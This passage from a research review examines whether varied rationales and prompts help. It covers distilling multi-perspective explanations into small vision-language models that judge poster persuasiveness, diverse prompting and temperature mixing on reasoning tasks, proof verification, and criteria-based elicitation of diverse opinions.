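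The amount of data seems to matter more than the mix. Phi, Gemma and LLaVA scored 3.1 to 3.9 points higher when trained on the full set of about 5,700 rationales than on the four-kind mix of 1,520, but Qwen scored 0.3 points lower. Lee and colleagues chose the training length by performance on a validation set, so training on the full set may also have lasted longer, and the extra rationales may not explain all of the gain.

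In the quality check, automatic judges flagged 22.6% of the rationales because a claim didn't match the picture or the argument didn't match the verdict. GPT-5 then scored the flagged rationales from 1 to 5 and rewrote those below 4, keeping the verdict and the structure. With the revised rationales, the four-kind mix led by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on Qwen, Phi and Gemma, and it trailed the best two-kind mix by 1.3 points on LLaVA.

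On Phi, the revision mattered more than the mix. It raised the two-kind mixes by 1.8 to 7.7 points but the four-kind mix by only 0.8. This may be because a broad mix limits the damage from a kind of rationale that the teacher writes badly, and that protection matters less once the bad rationales are gone.

But better rationales did not always make better training data. The four-kind mix lost 1.3 points on Qwen and 1.6 on LLaVA after the revision. One revised example concerns an unpersuasive poster that shows a person in despair in a cluttered room, with the message "Clean your home's windows". The original rationale focused on the despair and the clutter. The revised one also mentions the filthy windows and the cleaning supplies, so it is more accurate but gives more space to things that match the message. Lee and colleagues suggest that such changes make the negative examples less decisive.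 The students did become worse at recognising unpersuasive posters, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### Explanations against bare labels

A student can also learn from the posters and their correct verdicts alone. This takes much less effort because it needs no generated rationales, and it works almost as well. Training on all seven templates scored higher than label-only training by 0.5 points on Qwen, 1.1 on Phi and 3.6 on Gemma, but 0.4 points lower on LLaVA.

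The difference is statistically significant on Phi (p = 0.038) and Gemma (p = 0.042) but not on Qwen (p = 0.123) or LLaVA (p = 0.676). Each test resamples only five differences, one per seed, to estimate the uncertainty. On Gemma, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 8.0 points, so the true advantage could be negligible or large. Neither the Phi nor the Gemma result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four students.

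Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen and Phi with images from the web instead of AI-generated ones. Rationale training beat label-only training by 1.9 points on Qwen and 0.7 on Phi. With an equal mixture of web and AI-generated images, it did better on Qwen and equally well on Phi. The main result is therefore less likely to depend on some peculiarity of AI-generated images.

Training on any one of the seven templates gave lower scores than label-only training, by 0.5 to 8.4 points on Qwen and 3.7 to 13.7 points on Phi. The single-template scores may come from fewer runs, but most of the gaps are too large for that to matter much. Learning to write one kind of explanation seems to reduce a student's accuracy somewhat, and training on the merged set mostly recovers the loss. The four-kind mix of 1,520 rationales recovers it on Qwen and Gemma but stays below label-only training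 by 2.8 points on Phi and 4.3 points on LLaVA.

Rationale training clearly lets the students explain a verdict without losing accuracy. The label-trained students lost 5.5 to 9.4 points of balanced accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked them to reason before answering, and LLaVA answered without a rationale in 86.4% of cases. The rationale-trained students scored 6.0 to 10.5 points higher than the label-trained students given this instruction. The published confidence intervals for the four gaps are all exactly 9.94 points wide, which is hard to explain for four separate models, so the averages are more trustworthy than the intervals. For accuracy, label-trained students that are not asked to explain remain the stronger comparison.

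### Does better coverage explain the gain?

To explain why varied training data might help, Lee and colleagues rely on the coverage bound introduced above. It rests on a Lipschitz assumption, namely that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between the embeddings of two valid rationales. With ρ as the largest distance from any valid rationale to the nearest one in the training set, the bound is

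worst loss on any valid rationale ≤ worst loss on the training set + Lρ

Suppose L is 2, the worst loss on the training set is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3. The loss on any valid rationale is then at most 1.1. Adding a rationale from a neglected perspective might reduce ρ to 0.2 and the limit to 0.9. But if the new rationale is hard to learn and the student's loss on it is 0.8, the limit rises to 1.2.

For any finite collection of rationales with different embeddings, some value of L satisfies the assumption, so the bound is informative only if L is small. Lee and colleagues call the assumption idealised and don't estimate L. It may well be large, because a student's loss depends on how well it predicts each word. "That placard conveys its slogan" could have a far higher loss than "the sign shows the message" even if their embeddings are nearly identical. The bound also applies only to rationales for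 posters in the training set, and doesn't cover new posters or whether the final verdict is correct.

The evidence that coverage matters in practice comes from the students trained on a single template. Lee and colleagues ranked the seven templates by coverage distance and by the accuracy of the student trained on each. The rank correlation between better coverage and higher accuracy was 0.955 for Qwen and 0.786 for Phi. Both are high, but each is based on only seven templates, and at that sample size 0.786 only just reaches the usual threshold for significance.

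The correlation also doesn't test whether a varied set is better than a uniform one. A single template provides one rationale per poster, so its coverage distance is the average distance from that rationale to all the others in the pool, and a low value means the rationale is typical. The correlation therefore suggests only that typical rationales make better training data than unusual ones. A more relevant test would correlate coverage with accuracy across many mixtures of equal size, but the experiment with 1,520 rationales per training set had only five mixtures.

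### Are the explanations more faithful?

Lee and colleagues measure faithfulness in three ways, each of which gives a rationale a score of 0 or 1.

Groundedness measures whether the picture supports the rationale's main claims. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a balanced accuracy of 80.1% against the majority vote of three people. In a further check on 300 rationales, it disagreed with people on 42, and in 33 of those it rejected a rationale that they accepted, so it tends to be stricter than people.

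Consistency measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale. GPT-5 reads the rationale without seeing the picture and infers a verdict. The score is 1 if the inferred verdict matches the student's.

Sensitivity asks whether the evidence in the rationale affects the verdict. GPT-5 turns the rationale into an instruction to weaken that evidence, and an image editor changes the picture accordingly. If I is the original picture, I′ the edited one, m the message and ŷ the student's original verdict, the measure is

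Δ = log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m)

The score is 1 if Δ is positive, meaning the student has become less confident in its verdict. One poster recommends exercise balls and shows a colourful anatomical figure sitting on one. A rationale-trained student cited the figure as its main evidence. When the editor replaced the figure with an ordinary person and kept the ball, the student's verdict changed from "Yes" to "No".

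The next table gives averages over the four students, in per cent. The middle column covers students trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. They wrote rationales but were not rewarded for the content of these rationales.

| Measure | No training, told to reason | Reward for correct answers | Trained on rationales from seven templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 61.5 | 67.6 | 79.3 |
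| Consistency | 90.3 | 91.8 | 99.1 |
| Sensitivity | 75.1 | 59.2 | 65.7 |

Rationale training improved groundedness by 17.8 points and consistency by 8.8 points, but these gains cannot be attributed to diversity. The students in the first column had no training, so the comparison combines the effects of training in general, imitating a larger model and using several templates. A comparison with a student trained on a single template would isolate the effect of diversity, but Lee and colleagues did not score one.

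The gain in consistency probably has a simpler cause. The teachers knew the correct label when they wrote, so nearly every training rationale supports the verdict that follows it. In samples of the training data, 98.1–100% of the rationales were consistent. A student trained on one template would learn to do the same. Groundedness is also close to the teachers' level, which was 79.9–85.6% in those samples. It can rise without rationales to imitate. Qwen reached 86.8% when trained only with a reward for correct answers, compared with 81.9% after rationale training.

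Lower sensitivity is the only change that variety plausibly explains. Lee and colleagues point out that teacher models that must name several pieces of visual evidence will include some minor ones, and student models may learn to cite details that hardly affect their verdicts. However, while LLaVA's sensitivity fell from 79.5% to 57.2%, Gemma's rose from 63.4% to 69.3%.

The drop in sensitivity looks much smaller when compared with the effect of control edits, which are visible but irrelevant. These edits also lower a student's confidence about half the time, so the baseline is near 50%, not zero. On average, they lowered confidence 54.4% of the time for untrained students and 46.7% for rationale-trained students. Sensitivity exceeds these rates by 20.7 points before training and 19.0 after. Most of the apparent loss may therefore reflect a change in how the students react to any edit.

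Training also changed how often the students made the coffee-machine mistake of treating the presence of a relevant object as sufficient proof. GPT-6 Astra checked the rationales behind their "Yes" verdicts for this mistake. The share that made it fell from 64.6% to 25.7% on Phi, from 20.5% to 12.6% on Qwen and from 13.9% to 11.4% on LLaVA, but rose from 1.8% to 4.4% on Gemma. This comparison, too, is with untrained students, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

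A faithful rationale is not a reliable sign of a correct verdict, even after rationale training. After training, the rationale was both grounded and consistent for 71.5–83.1% of correct verdicts, depending on the student, and for 73.7–80.9% of wrong ones, up from 40.0–64.7% of wrong ones before training. Training mainly removed the wrong verdicts that a reader could have spotted from a faulty rationale, which fell from 21.8% of all verdicts to 5.9%. Wrong verdicts with a sound-looking rationale fell only from 22% to 20%. A reader who checks the rationales will therefore find fewer faults in them, but will also catch a smaller share of the wrong verdicts.

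Lee and colleagues also scored Qwen and Gemma on 246 harder posters, on which raters split two against two. The rationale-trained students' explanations were about as grounded and consistent as on ordinary posters, but sensitivity fell by 22.7 points on Qwen, to 51.9%, and by 18.8 points on Gemma, to 50.6%. Irrelevant edits produce similar levels on ordinary posters. The test used only one seed, but it suggests that readers can learn little from the cited evidence about what drives the verdict on contested posters.

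### Variety from sampling and from other models

Other training studies create variety without perspective prompts, and some better isolate the effect of that variety. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MCC-KD*, used rationales from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train smaller models on mathematics and commonsense questions. They raised the sampling temperature to 1.3, but the rationales were often still nearly identical. For a question about a singer's income, three samples all calculated 36 songs a year, then $72,000 a year, then $216,000.

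Chen and colleagues therefore added a filter. It splits each rationale into three-word sequences and calculates the Jaccard similarity of every pair of rationales. This is the number of sequences the two share divided by the number that occur in either. The filter then discards one rationale from the most similar pair and repeats this until five remain.

The control condition used five randomly chosen rationales per question, with the same proportion of correct ones. With LLaMA-7B as the student, accuracy on grade-school problems was 41.67% with the filtered rationales and 39.55% with the random ones. On three other datasets, the filter raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 points. These are averages of three runs on development sets, one of which has only 150 problems, where a gain of 1.2 points is about two problems. Even so, this is a fairer test of variety than comparing 5,700 rationales with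 820.

It is less clear what kind of variety helped, because the filter can't distinguish a new solution from a new wording. It probably removes near-copies reliably, but it would treat "the sign shows the message" and "the sign states the message" as completely different because they share no three-word sequence. Accuracy rose considerably when Chen and colleagues went from two rationales per question to five, but much less from five to ten.

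Patnaik and colleagues got their variety from two variants of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on separate random halves of a dataset so that they would behave differently. Each variant writes a rationale and then revises both its own and the other's. The variants then learn to prefer the rationales that make the correct answer more likely. At answer time, a small controller model selects which variant writes and which revises.

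This system scored 81.06% on grade-school mathematics. When Patnaik and colleagues replaced the two variants with repeated sampling from one model, the score fell to 71.74%, and it fell by 6.8 to 9.0 points on four other datasets. These drops reflect more than the difference between structured variety and random sampling, because the full system also benefits from the controller and from having one variant revise the other's work. When a single variant from the full system wrote and revised its own rationales, it scored about 77.3% on mathematics. So roughly four of the nine points on mathematics come from cooperation at answer time, and the rest from differences in training.

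The two variants' first-draft rationales scored 0.68 to 0.80 on a BLEU-based measure of diversity, where 1 means no overlap. Patnaik and colleagues don't report this score for repeated samples from one model, so it is unclear whether the two variants produced more varied rationales than one model would have. Human raters judged one of the two first drafts better in 62.7% of cases. The benefit may therefore come partly from learning from a better and a worse rationale, whether or not they take different perspectives.

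Another option is to use different models. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training on critiques of 100 attempted solutions to one mathematics problem. The trained model averaged 42.2 on a set of benchmarks when the attempts came from ten models, compared with 38.7 when they all came from one strong model and 37.6 when they all came from a weaker one. The number of attempts was equal, but the ten models differed in skill as well as approach, and their attempts included different mistakes for the critiques to correct.

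Variety in the questions, by contrast, may matter little. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), training on 500 mathematics problems with 128 sampled solutions each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with four solutions each. Many explanations of a few hundred posters might therefore be enough, although this result comes from long solutions to problems with one right answer.

The benefit of varied training data may also depend on how people use the trained model. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) reports that training on solutions with different strategies improved performance in competitive programming and story planning when the model could make repeated attempts. A model that can use several strategies has more chances to find one that works. The students in the poster experiments wrote one rationale and gave one verdict, so their scores could not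 reflect that advantage.

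## Several solution approaches against repeated sampling on problems with one right answer

A model can also benefit from several rationales without extra training if it writes them when it answers and combines them. Most tests of this use problems in mathematics, logic or planning, because a program can check the final answer. This makes it easy to see whether the answers improve, but few studies check whether the solutions differ in more than wording.

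### Letting the model propose the approaches

The usual starting point is the 2023 work by Naik and colleagues. Their main models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but later studies use similar designs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Show the model a random question from the dataset and ask it to name up to five ways of solving it. Repeat this 100 times and keep the three to five most frequent approaches.
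2. Ask the model for suitable personas, such as Alan Turing or an invented mathematician called Dr. Patel. Using no persona is also an option.
3. Try the combinations of persona and approach on fewer than 20 questions with known answers, and keep the best ones.
4. Have GPT-4 rewrite the worked examples to match. In one example about lost golf balls, one version subtracts directly, another draws a diagram and a third sets up an equation.
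5. Run the prompts on new questions and take a majority vote.

The last step has two versions. DIV-SE runs each prompt in a separate call, and IDIV-SE puts all the approaches into one.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for prompts with no worked examples. DIV-SE used five prompts for algebra and three for the other tasks. Self-consistency sampled from a plain step-by-step prompt.

| Task and model | One answer | Self-consistency, same number of calls as DIV-SE | Self-consistency, ten calls | IDIV-SE | DIV-SE |
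|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems, GPT-3.5 | 59.0 | 63.4 | – | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| Commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 72.0 | – | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Rearranging 3 blocks, GPT-4 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Rearranging 4 or 5 blocks, GPT-4 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 69.6 |
| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |

DIV-SE beat self-consistency on every task at an equal number of calls. Its largest gain was on graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours. This gain is also the hardest to interpret. An external program picked a valid colouring from the three answers, so one correct answer was enough. Naik and colleagues describe using this program for their own two methods but not for self-consistency. Better prompts must also have contributed, because three prompts can together solve 97% of the problems only if they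 average at least 32% each, more than twice the score of the step-by-step prompt.

Better individual prompts also explain much of the gain elsewhere. On the harder block problems, three of the new prompts scored 55.8%, 57.8% and 58.8% on their own, compared with 42.0% for an older prompt. The best of them alone accounts for about 60% of the improvement from 42.0% to 69.6%. On algebra with worked examples, the Dr. Patel persona raised GPT-3.5 from 57.5% to 65.8%, more than half the improvement needed to reach DIV-SE's 72.8%.

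The rest of the gain on the block problems does seem to come from diversity. Assuming the vote used those three prompts, it would score 71.5% if they succeeded independently, no two wrong plans matched, and ties were broken at random. That is close to the actual 69.6%, whereas ten samples from the plain prompt scored only 1.2 points more than a single answer. These results suggest that the approaches failed on largely different problems. A direct test would sample the best new prompt three times, but Naik and colleagues don't report one. They also didn't measure how much the solutions differed.

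The method needs a model that can follow the approaches. GPT-3.5 solved 6% of the three-block problems, and neither version helped. On algebra, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-70B, an open model, rose from 31.3% to 32.0% with DIV-SE but fell to 27.0% with IDIV-SE. When the prompts included worked examples, both versions raised its accuracy from 29.1% to almost 40%.

IDIV-SE uses fewer calls than DIV-SE but is usually less accurate. To test whether early mistakes spread to later approaches, Naik and colleagues took algebra problems on which all five approaches had given the same wrong answer, and reran the last two approaches in a new session. If the model didn't repeat the wrong answer within three attempts, they counted the case as a spread error. They found rates of 5.5% and 6.2%, which are similar in size to the accuracy gap between IDIV-SE and DIV-SE. The test may count some random changes of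 answer as spread errors, and it misses mistakes that spread to only some of the approaches.

### Choosing a set of prompts that differ

Naik and colleagues kept the prompts that scored best, even if they resembled each other. *Dipper*, an anonymous conference submission, describes a method that also rewards differences between the prompts. GPT-4o writes 200 reasoning prompts, such as "Think Like a Lawyer", from seven examples. A selection procedure then looks for the set with the highest score:

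V = log det(RRᵀ) + α Σ uᵢ

Each row of R is the embedding of one prompt, scaled to length 1, and uᵢ is that prompt's accuracy on a few trial questions. The number α sets the weight of accuracy against diversity. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span, so it is larger when they point in different directions. For two prompts with cosine similarity c, it equals 1 − c², which is 0.19 when c = 0.9 and 0.91 when c = 0.3. The procedure starts with the most accurate prompt and repeatedly adds the one that raises V most.

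The clearest test compares, without this selection, three ways of getting seven answers from Qwen2-MATH-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on competition problems. Seven samples from the same prompt gave 55.76% accuracy after a vote. Seven different prompts, used once each, gave 57.31%. Sampling each of these prompts seven times gave an average of 56.55%. About half of the 1.55-point gain therefore comes from using better prompts. The other 0.76 points come from mixing them, and amount to fewer than four of the 480 test questions.

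Mixing the prompts hardly changed the variety of the final answers. The seven votes contained about three different answers on average, whether they came from one prompt or seven.

The full method did better. With nine selected prompts, the small model scored almost ten points higher than with a single answer, and the method beat repeated sampling at the same number of answers. But the method first tested 200 prompts on 20 questions each, a search that took 4,000 trial answers, and the repeated-sampling baseline had no such search. A fairer baseline would sample the best of those 200 prompts nine times.

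The trial set is also too small to rank the prompts well. For a prompt that is right half the time, accuracy on 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 points, while the accuracies of the 200 prompts on a larger sample ranged only from about 46% to 56%. Much of the accuracy term in V is therefore noise, and the method may do better than taking the top-scoring prompts partly because it relies less on that term.

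*Dipper* measures diversity between prompts and between final answers, but not between solutions. Two different prompts can lead to the same solution, and standard text measures may not reveal this. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the poster study) had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Bigram and embedding distances often disagreed with these judgments. Correct solutions to one problem typically shared about 61% of their words because they restate the same conditions and set-up, and this overlap hides differences in method. After light rewording, solutions with the same approach measured further apart than solutions with different approaches.

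When the same group used a language model to sort solutions by approach, sets with more approaches gave larger gains at answer time. This result supports the idea behind *Dipper*, but it doesn't show that different prompts reliably produce sets with more approaches.

### Mixing good and bad prompts

A majority vote gives a bad prompt as much weight as a good one. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, used nine short prompts: six instructive, such as "Let's think step by step", two misleading, such as "Don't think. Just feel.", and one irrelevant, "It's a beautiful day". Their main results cover two of the four models they tested, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-14B, on six tasks. A vote over all nine prompts beat the best single prompt in only one of the 12 model-task pairs, and a vote without the two misleading prompts did so in three.

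Comparing the vote with the best single prompt is demanding, because the best prompt is known only after the test. But the vote often failed easier comparisons too. On grade-school problems with LLaMA-3-8B, the seven-prompt vote scored 57.8%, while the seven prompts averaged 57.6% on their own. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, Qwen-14B scored between 13.2% and 23.2% with the individual prompts, but only 8.8% with the vote. A vote can score lower than every individual prompt when the wrong answers match each other more often than the right ones do.

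Yuan and colleagues therefore select prompts separately for each question. Their method runs every prompt and scores each run by how strongly information flows from the question to the prompt and the rationale, which it estimates from the model's attention weights and their gradients. It then takes a vote among the answers from the highest-scoring runs. This beat the best single prompt in all 12 cases, usually by one to three points.

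They also used this selective vote to compare prompts of the same type with "complementary" prompts of different types. Adding the irrelevant prompt to the six instructive ones changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points, with eight increases and four decreases. Adding the misleading prompts made little difference on mathematics, but it lowered LLaMA-3's score on commonsense questions from 67.6% to 52.2% and Qwen's score on causal judgement from 29.4% to 2.1%. The causal judgement questions are yes-or-no, so a score of 2.1% probably means the program could not read most of the answers.

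This comparison provides little evidence about perspectives, because the types differ in how helpful they are, not in the method they suggest. The groups also contain different numbers of prompts, and Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much the rationales differed.

*Mixture of Rationale* (Li, Shou and Liu, 2024) compared the rationales that 11 prompts produced for questions about images. Some of the prompts are general, such as "Let's think", and others are specific, for example asking about the scenario or naming an object from the question. The rationales' average embedding similarities formed two clusters, one for each kind of prompt. Rationales within a cluster were very similar, so the 11 prompts seem to have produced about two types of rationale. The main text and the appendix give the clusters opposite labels, but this doesn't affect the pattern. The study didn't include a comparison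 with repeated runs of one prompt, and rationales from prompts that name an object may cluster simply because they repeat that name.

The method keeps the rationales whose embeddings are closest to that of the question and image, and feeds them together into the part of the model that writes the answer. On true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs, it raised the OFA model's score from 47.4% to 60.8%. OFA scored 53.2% with the best single rationale and 55.2% with a majority vote over two, so most of the gain over a single rationale came from how the method selects and merges rationales. OFA's original score was below chance because it sometimes gave answers other than yes or no, so part of the improvement may be better formatting. A second model, VL-T5, improved only from 50.1% to 51.3%.

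On science and technology questions, OFA did best with one selected rationale. On the full set of knowledge questions, both models did slightly worse with the method than with no rationale. Li and colleagues did not compare the method with repeated sampling, so the results don't show whether different prompts work better than repeated runs of one prompt. Both models are also tiny by current standards, with around 200 million parameters.

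### Merging several plans into one

In *Diverge to Induce Prompting*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2025) combine the approaches before the model solves the problem, whereas a vote can only choose among finished answers. The model lists five high-level approaches in one call and expands them into five step-by-step plans in another. A third call merges these into one plan, and a fourth uses that plan to answer the question.

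The experiments covered 20 models and settings on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The method beat plain step-by-step prompting every time, by 0.6 to 6.7 points. It also helped two models with built-in reasoning on a newer set of reasoning questions from LiveBench, where o4 Mini rose from 82.5% to 91.0% and Grok 3 Mini, at its high reasoning setting, rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. The largest gain, 30.5 points for Llama 4 Scout, came partly from better compliance with the required answer format.

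A single approach gives most of the benefit. Chen, Huang and Chen varied the number of approaches for ten of the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, these models averaged 84.0% with plain prompting, 86.4% with the full procedure and one approach, and 87.0% with five. Planning before answering therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. Seven approaches did no better than five on average, and some models got worse.

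The method produces fewer tokens than self-consistency for similar accuracy, but the saving is smaller than in the paper's main comparison. With Llama 4 Scout, the method scored 84.46% and produced about 1,560 tokens per question. Self-consistency with 20 samples scored 84.17% and produced about 7,530 tokens, but with five samples it scored 84.41% and produced only about 1,880. Self-consistency with three samples is a fairer baseline because it used only slightly fewer tokens than the method, counting input and output. The method scored 1.9 points higher than this baseline on Scout and 1.2 points higher on Llama 4 Maverick.

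Chen, Huang and Chen did not measure how much the five plans differed. They also did not test repeated sampling with the one-approach version, a comparison that would show whether the additional approaches are worth the extra computation.

### Varying the temperature instead of the prompt

Repeated sampling can also improve without a change of prompt. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied whether several attempts at a problem should use different sampling temperatures. Their measure is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. It suits tasks where a program can pick out a correct answer, such as writing code that must pass tests. If attempt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the attempts are independent, then

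pass@K = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

Suppose one problem has a 20% success rate per attempt at a low temperature and 2% at a high one, and a second, equally common problem has these rates reversed. Ten attempts at either temperature solve 54% of such problems on average, while five attempts at each temperature solve 70%. But if the lower success rate is 12% instead of 2%, a single temperature solves 81% and the mixture solves 83%. Ten attempts at a temperature in between, with a 17% success rate on both problems, would solve 84%, slightly more than the mixture.

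Real problems mostly resemble the second case. Orly and colleagues tested four models on coding, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For most combinations of model and problem, they drew around 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures and calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures. For some numbers of attempts, this mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10%, but the advantage was much smaller when the single temperature was chosen separately for each number of attempts.

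This comparison keeps the prompt and the number of attempts the same, so it isolates the effect of temperature, but it doesn't measure differences between the solutions. Tests of perspective prompts should therefore run repeated sampling at a temperature suited to the number of samples. Naik and colleagues used 0.7 for self-consistency throughout, so tuning might have made that baseline somewhat stronger.

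### Tests on newer reasoning models

Current reasoning models explore and check different ideas within a single response, which leaves less for a prompt to add. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares asking for one solution with asking for several strategies in one response, on 80 mathematics problems. The versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek it tested did about equally well either way. Claude did significantly worse when asked for several strategies, even though a problem counted as solved if any of them reached the right answer. It solved eight problems only with the single-solution prompt and one only with the several-strategies prompt (p = 0.039). All four models solved more than 95% of the problems with the single-solution prompt, so there was almost no room for improvement.

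Nitarach used harder problems and separate attempts. gpt-oss-120b attempted each of 50 olympiad-level problems eight times, and a weighted vote decided the answer. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures that added prompts for trying small cases, working backwards and classifying the problem first solved 40, 40 and 38.

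Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but each mixture ran only once, and all three scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline. The added prompts were also weaker, scoring 37, 39 and 36 when used for all eight attempts. If mixing had no effect, the mixtures should score about the weighted averages of their parts, which are 38.6, 38.2 and 37.8. They scored 0.2 to 1.8 problems higher than this. That would fit a small benefit from diversity that the weaker prompts cancel out, but it could also be chance.

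Majority voting limits how much diversity can help, because a new approach may produce a correct answer that then loses the vote. The best run with a vote solved 42 problems, while the model produced at least one correct answer to about 45.5 problems in 20 attempts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends reporting the quality of the pool of candidate answers separately from the performance of the whole system, which has to choose one of them.

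The pool does improve in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026). A planner model writes four different outlines in one response, and a small reasoning model then solves the problem once from each outline. Sixteen rounds give 64 solutions, which Wu and colleagues compare with 64 ordinary samples. In theory, the benefit could be large. If each of four attempts solves 25% of problems, independent attempts together solve about 68%, while attempts that never succeed on the same problem together solve all of them.

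The next table shows results in per cent for Qwen3-1.7B on three years of an American high-school competition, 90 problems in total.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 25.4 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
| Outlines from an untrained 1.7B planner | 25.2 | 39.5 | 57.8 |
| Outlines from a trained 1.7B planner | 27.5 | 41.1 | 62.2 |

With the untrained planner, a single attempt was no more accurate than before, but 64 attempts solved four more problems. Better individual prompts can't explain that gain. They may explain part of the larger gain from the trained planner, which also improved single attempts. The comparisons used the same number of solutions and the same limit on solution length, although the outlines add some tokens.

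Wu and colleagues also measured diversity, using GPT-5 mini to group the solutions by approach. Both planners produced more distinct groups than repeated sampling. Training the planner didn't increase the total variety, but it did increase the variety among correct solutions. The solver followed its outline only about 70% of the time and sometimes switched to another approach when the first one failed. These results all depend on having a way to recognise a correct solution. With only four attempts, the untrained planner's advantage was 0.6 points.

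Voting has given more promising results in checking proofs, where the right answer is whether the proof is valid. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller open models accept too many flawed proofs. A model sometimes repeats the faulty step and approves it, and sometimes fills in a missing argument without saying so. One of the paper's specialised prompts uses this second tendency by having the model repair the proof and reject it if the repair is more than trivial.

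They used a coding agent to search for prompts that expose such errors. In 140 flawed proofs, gpt-oss-120b identified all but three of the errors with a set of 12 prompts, and 108 with the strictest single prompt. Some pairs of prompts led to opposite verdicts on about half of the proofs, so the judgements differed as well as the wording. But the prompts were too harsh to use alone, and with some of them the model rejected over a third of the correct proofs.

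A second search produced a more balanced set of 12 calls, with a general prompt run five times and seven specialised prompts run once each. The system accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one dataset, Qwen3.5-35B reached a balanced accuracy of 85.2% with this set, compared with 75.5% using the best single prompt once per proof. Part of the gain may come from making 12 calls instead of one.

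The specialised prompts may also help by correcting a bias that a model's samples share, which repeated sampling would leave in place. A prompt to look for missing steps can change the verdict of a model that tends to overlook them, and the general prompts help keep it from rejecting sound proofs. Nitarach's extra strategies had no comparable weakness to correct. The proof-checking gains depended on a long search using hundreds of proofs with known verdicts, but the same prompts also improved the other open models without further tuning.

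## Prompting for opinions, ideas and stories that have no single right answer

A program can check the answer to an algebra problem, but not an opinion on whether it is good to work hard. Such a question doesn't need a majority vote either, so the different answers can themselves be the desired output. Ten reasonable opinions or ten product ideas are usually more useful than one of them repeated ten times. But without a correct answer, it is harder to tell whether extra variety is useful. The additional ideas might be better than the first ones, or the opinions might come closer to the range that people hold. Most studies of these tasks measure variety in some detail but don't test for either benefit.

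### Naming the values behind an opinion

Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced criteria-based prompting in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* The model receives a statement and lists as many opinions as it can, as if from different people. For each opinion, it writes "Agree" or "Disagree", then a few words for the values behind that stance (the criteria), then a one-sentence reason. For the statement "It's okay to have privacy", the criteria in one sample opinion that agrees are personal boundaries and autonomy, and in one that disagrees they are transparency and trust. The method relies on the idea that people's values shape their opinions, so a model that names different values first should give different reasons.

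The comparison prompt was free-form. It left out the criteria but was otherwise the same, including the ten reasons in its worked example. The statements were 500 social norms from the Social-Chem-101 dataset and 67 claims from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. The diversity score is the average embedding distance between the reasons for a statement, so a higher score means more varied reasons.

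| Model | Social norms, free-form | Social norms, criteria | Debate claims, free-form | Debate claims, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.205 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.266 | 0.319 | 0.135 | 0.191 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.287 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.283 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.353 | 0.355 | 0.348 | 0.376 |
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
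| GPT-4, no worked example | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

Naming criteria helped the weakest models most and made little difference to GPT-4. Without a worked example, naming criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied. Five examples gave less variety than one, probably because the models stayed closer to the examples. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On social norms, GPT-4 with the free-form prompt gave more varied reasons than any other model did with criteria. All these models are now old, and since the weakest gained most, there is little reason to expect a large gain on current ones.

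Hayati and colleagues tested how many different opinions a model can produce before it repeats itself. They had it write one opinion and then extend the list in steps, up to 20. They counted the distinct criteria in the list, using GPT-4 to merge words with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness". Two people checked a sample of the merged groups and accepted about 81% of them. For a typical social norm or debate claim, the list contained seven or eight distinct criteria on each side. It contained only four or five per side for deciding whether a text was hate speech, and 20 for continuing a story.

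These are counts of criteria, not opinions. One opinion can name three criteria, which is how a single set of 20 stories reached 47. Ten agreeing opinions that name two or three criteria each would name 20 to 30 in all, so a total of only eight different criteria implies a lot of repetition. Eight may not be a limit, though, because the curves had not obviously levelled off at 20 opinions.

Crowdworkers then wrote at least three opinions per side on some of the same statements. One worker usually covered fewer criteria than GPT-4, but two together often matched or exceeded it. The workers' combined opinions covered an average of 9.2 to 11.0 criteria per side, compared with 7.9 to 8.3 for GPT-4.

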